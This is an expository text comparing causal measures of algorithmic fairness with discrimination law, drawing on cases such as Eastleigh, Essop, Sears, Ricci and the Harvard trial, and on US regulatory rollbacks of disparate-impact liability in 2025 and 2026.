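Researchers often equate disparate treatment with the direct effect of a sensitive attribute and disparate impact with its indirect effect. Grabowicz and colleagues agree about disparate treatment but not about disparate impact, because business necessity permits some indirect influence. An analyst can answer this objection by excluding legally accepted paths from the indirect effect, but the legal and causal concepts still differ in other ways.

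Whether a path is justified can depend on the lender's intent. The American credit rules issued in 2026 still forbid lenders to use neutral criteria as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Suppose two banks use identical models that include neighbourhood but not race. One bank chose neighbourhood to keep Black borrowers out, and the other chose it because it predicts default. Race has no direct effect in either model, yet the first bank has committed disparate treatment. No attribution method could distinguish the banks, nor could Kilbertus and colleagues' causal criterion for proxy discrimination. A claimant would need evidence of purpose, such as internal messages.

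European courts are more willing to find direct discrimination without a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man paid 75 pence while his wife, also 61, paid nothing. The House of Lords called this direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. In a causal graph, sex influences the price only through a mediator, pension status. If an auditor accepted pension status as a resolving variable, the proximate test would give sex a value of zero.

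Disparate impact does not require the sensitive attribute to influence anything. If religion and neighbourhood were correlated only through family origins, the indirect effect of religion on a lender's decisions would be zero, but a rule based on neighbourhood could still disadvantage one religious group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the pass rate of ethnic-minority candidates in a British civil-service test was 40.3 percent of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, but did have to show that the test put the group at a disadvantage and that they themselves had suffered it. To measure that kind of effect, an analyst would change the test and leave the candidates as they are.

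The law also differs from rules under which one acceptable mediator justifies a whole path. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) divides mediators into explaining variables and proxies. In its hiring example, an employer can justify a disparity between political groups by candidates' community service but not by their home addresses. The paper treats a path with several mediators as justified if at least one is explaining, much as a single resolving variable blocks a path in Kilbertus and colleagues' definition. If community service influenced where people lived and the employer looked only at addresses, the path would count as justified under this rule, even though a court would expect the employer to defend its use of addresses.

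Predicting well does not make a variable necessary, either. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a business could claim that any feature that improves its predictions is necessary. Model 3 adds 0.46 for department 1, and 0.06 of this comes from the committee's bonus for men. That extra 0.06 helps predict the committee's past decisions, but the university could hardly call it necessary. A claimant could propose the model trained with sex and then averaged, which adds only 0.40. The proximate test gives sex a value of zero in both models, but a court could consider how much weight department should have.

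Finally, American courts do not let one disparity cancel another. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones, so the final result favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed those who had failed the test to challenge it. Reporting only the total effect would have hidden the disparity in the test results.

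Correcting for a disparity can itself be unlawful. A model that subtracts 0.24 for every man to offset men's choice of department treats people differently because of sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. This is a serious obstacle to fairness methods that use sex or race as an input to cancel an unfair path.

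### Cases that depended on a control variable

Claimants and defendants who bring rival statistical analyses to court often disagree about which mediators to hold fixed. American courts are fairly tolerant of analyses that omit relevant variables. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a regression showed that Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service earned $331 less in 1974, and $395 less in 1975, than white employees with the same job title, education and length of service. An appeals court rejected the analysis because it left out other influences on pay. The Supreme Court disagreed and said that such omissions normally affect how convincing a regression is, not whether a court may consider it.

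*EEOC v. Sears* (1988) resembles the Berkeley dispute more closely. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, accused the department store of keeping women out of well-paid commission sales jobs. From 1973 to 1980, women made up 61 percent of applicants for full-time sales jobs but 27 percent of hires for full-time commission sales. The EEOC adjusted for differences such as experience, but assumed that equally qualified men and women were equally interested in the work. Sears replied that women tended to prefer other sales jobs, which were less competitive and had steadier pay.

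The application forms did not record which kind of sales job people wanted, so nobody could adjust for interest directly. A short calculation shows how much it would have had to explain. If Sears had hired the same share of interested men and interested women, the raw figures would require male applicants to be about four times as likely as female applicants to want commission work:

$$\frac{0.73 / 0.27}{0.39 / 0.61} \approx 4.2.$$

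Differences in experience would lower this number. The courts accepted Sears's evidence about interest, which came largely from managers and surveys, and ruled for the company. A historian testifying for the commission had argued that women's apparent preferences reflected the jobs employers offered them. On that view, Sears had helped create the mediator it used in its defense. The courts seem to have given great weight to interest, which neither side had measured among the applicants.

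The trial over Harvard's admissions depended on the "personal rating" that admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as courage and kindness. Asian American applicants received lower ratings on average. The expert for the group suing Harvard left the rating out, arguing that race had influenced it, and found a significant penalty for Asian Americans. Harvard's expert included it, and the penalty became too small to distinguish from zero. The trial judge found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans in 2019. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because of the university's open use of race and did not settle which expert was right.

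In Britain the same dispute can arise over whom to compare. *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice*, decided by the UK Supreme Court together with *Essop*, concerned prison chaplains whose pay rose with length of service. The prison service had employed only Christian chaplains on salaries until 2002, so Muslim chaplains had shorter service and lower average pay. An appeal tribunal had compared only chaplains hired since 2002, and among them the gap disappeared. The Supreme Court insisted on comparing all chaplains and found that the pay scale put Muslims at a disadvantage. Naeem still lost, because an employment tribunal had found the scale justified while the service was moving to a shorter one. The court thus dealt with length of service when it considered justification, instead of removing it from the statistics at the start. This method is clearer because the employer has to defend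 the mediator openly.

### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have followed it in several areas:

- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims, from its rules on equal credit opportunity. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the law's text does not provide for such claims, although the rules had recognised them since 1977. The change took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.
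- **Federally funded programmes.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.
- **Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact rule and leave the matter to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) proposed similar changes for the programmes it funds. Neither proposal was final at that point.
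- **Employment.** The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It has also revoked separate guidance on arrest and conviction records, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

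*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the most far-reaching argument, made in a June 9, 2026 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office would presume that employment practices are job-related and reject only irrational or arbitrary ones. Claimants would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity, and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. Under this approach, almost any mediator with a plausible link to the job would be acceptable, and the diploma requirement in *Griggs* might well have survived.

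An opinion of this kind does not bind the courts, and an agency cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 law. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in housing in 2015, and that ruling also covers mortgages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the new credit rule to matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. The change has a greater effect on federally funded programmes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under the agencies' disparate-impact rules, so enforcement ends when an agency drops its rule.

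The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the credit rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two other organisations filed suit against it in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Borrowers can therefore still argue that the credit law covers disparate impact, but they would have to persuade a judge that the bureau is wrong.

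State law fills some of the gap. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects in housing to its statutes in May 2026. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment, education and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

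Lenders are contesting New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule in federal court, arguing that it pushes them toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). *Ricci* involved the same conflict. The lenders' argument is strong when a lender adjusts applicants' scores by race, but weaker when it replaces a variable with another that predicts equally well for everyone.

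The EU has been adding duties instead. Its pay transparency directive, which member states had until June 2026 to adopt, requires larger employers to report pay gaps between men and women doing the same work or work of equal value. An employer with a gap of 5 percent or more in any category of work must review pay jointly with workers' representatives, unless it justifies the gap by objective, gender-neutral criteria or corrects it within six months. The comparison holds the category of work fixed, so it would not reveal that an employer steers women into lower-paid categories. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not prescribe a measure of fairness or an attribution method.

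### Attribution and causal paths as evidence

No court or regulator appears to have accepted a Shapley value or a path-specific effect as proof of discrimination. Rajamanickam's mortgage study and Grabowicz and colleagues' use of SHAP are research, not evidence from a case. Courts have long accepted regression, however. In a linear model, the coefficient of race or sex, with the mediators held fixed, estimates the direct effect and depends on the same assumptions about hidden causes.

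Regulators accept something close to a Shapley value for another purpose. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, a duty the 2026 changes left in place. The official commentary on the credit rules allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. If the credit score is a sum of separate terms, the difference between the applicant's points for a factor and the average points for it is exactly that factor's marginal Shapley value. But lenders may not score race or sex, and may score age only within limits, so the list of reasons cannot reveal whether race or sex influenced the score through other factors.

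The Court of Justice took a similar approach to explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a phone contract because of an automated credit score. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an explanation describes changes to the model's inputs but not what caused those inputs to differ between people.

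Binkyte and colleagues think experts could bring causal graphs into court and classify each mediator as an explaining variable or a proxy. They cite three cases about automated tools as signs of how courts handle causation, but none of the rulings depended on a causal graph. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), about software for matching DNA, the New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the source code. Binkyte and colleagues say instead that the court relied on general expert opinion because examining the program could take eight and a half years. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score that used the defendant's sex, because including sex made the predictions more accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service should have checked whether its risk assessments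 were valid for Indigenous offenders. The service could have done this by comparing predictions with outcomes, without tracing any causal path.
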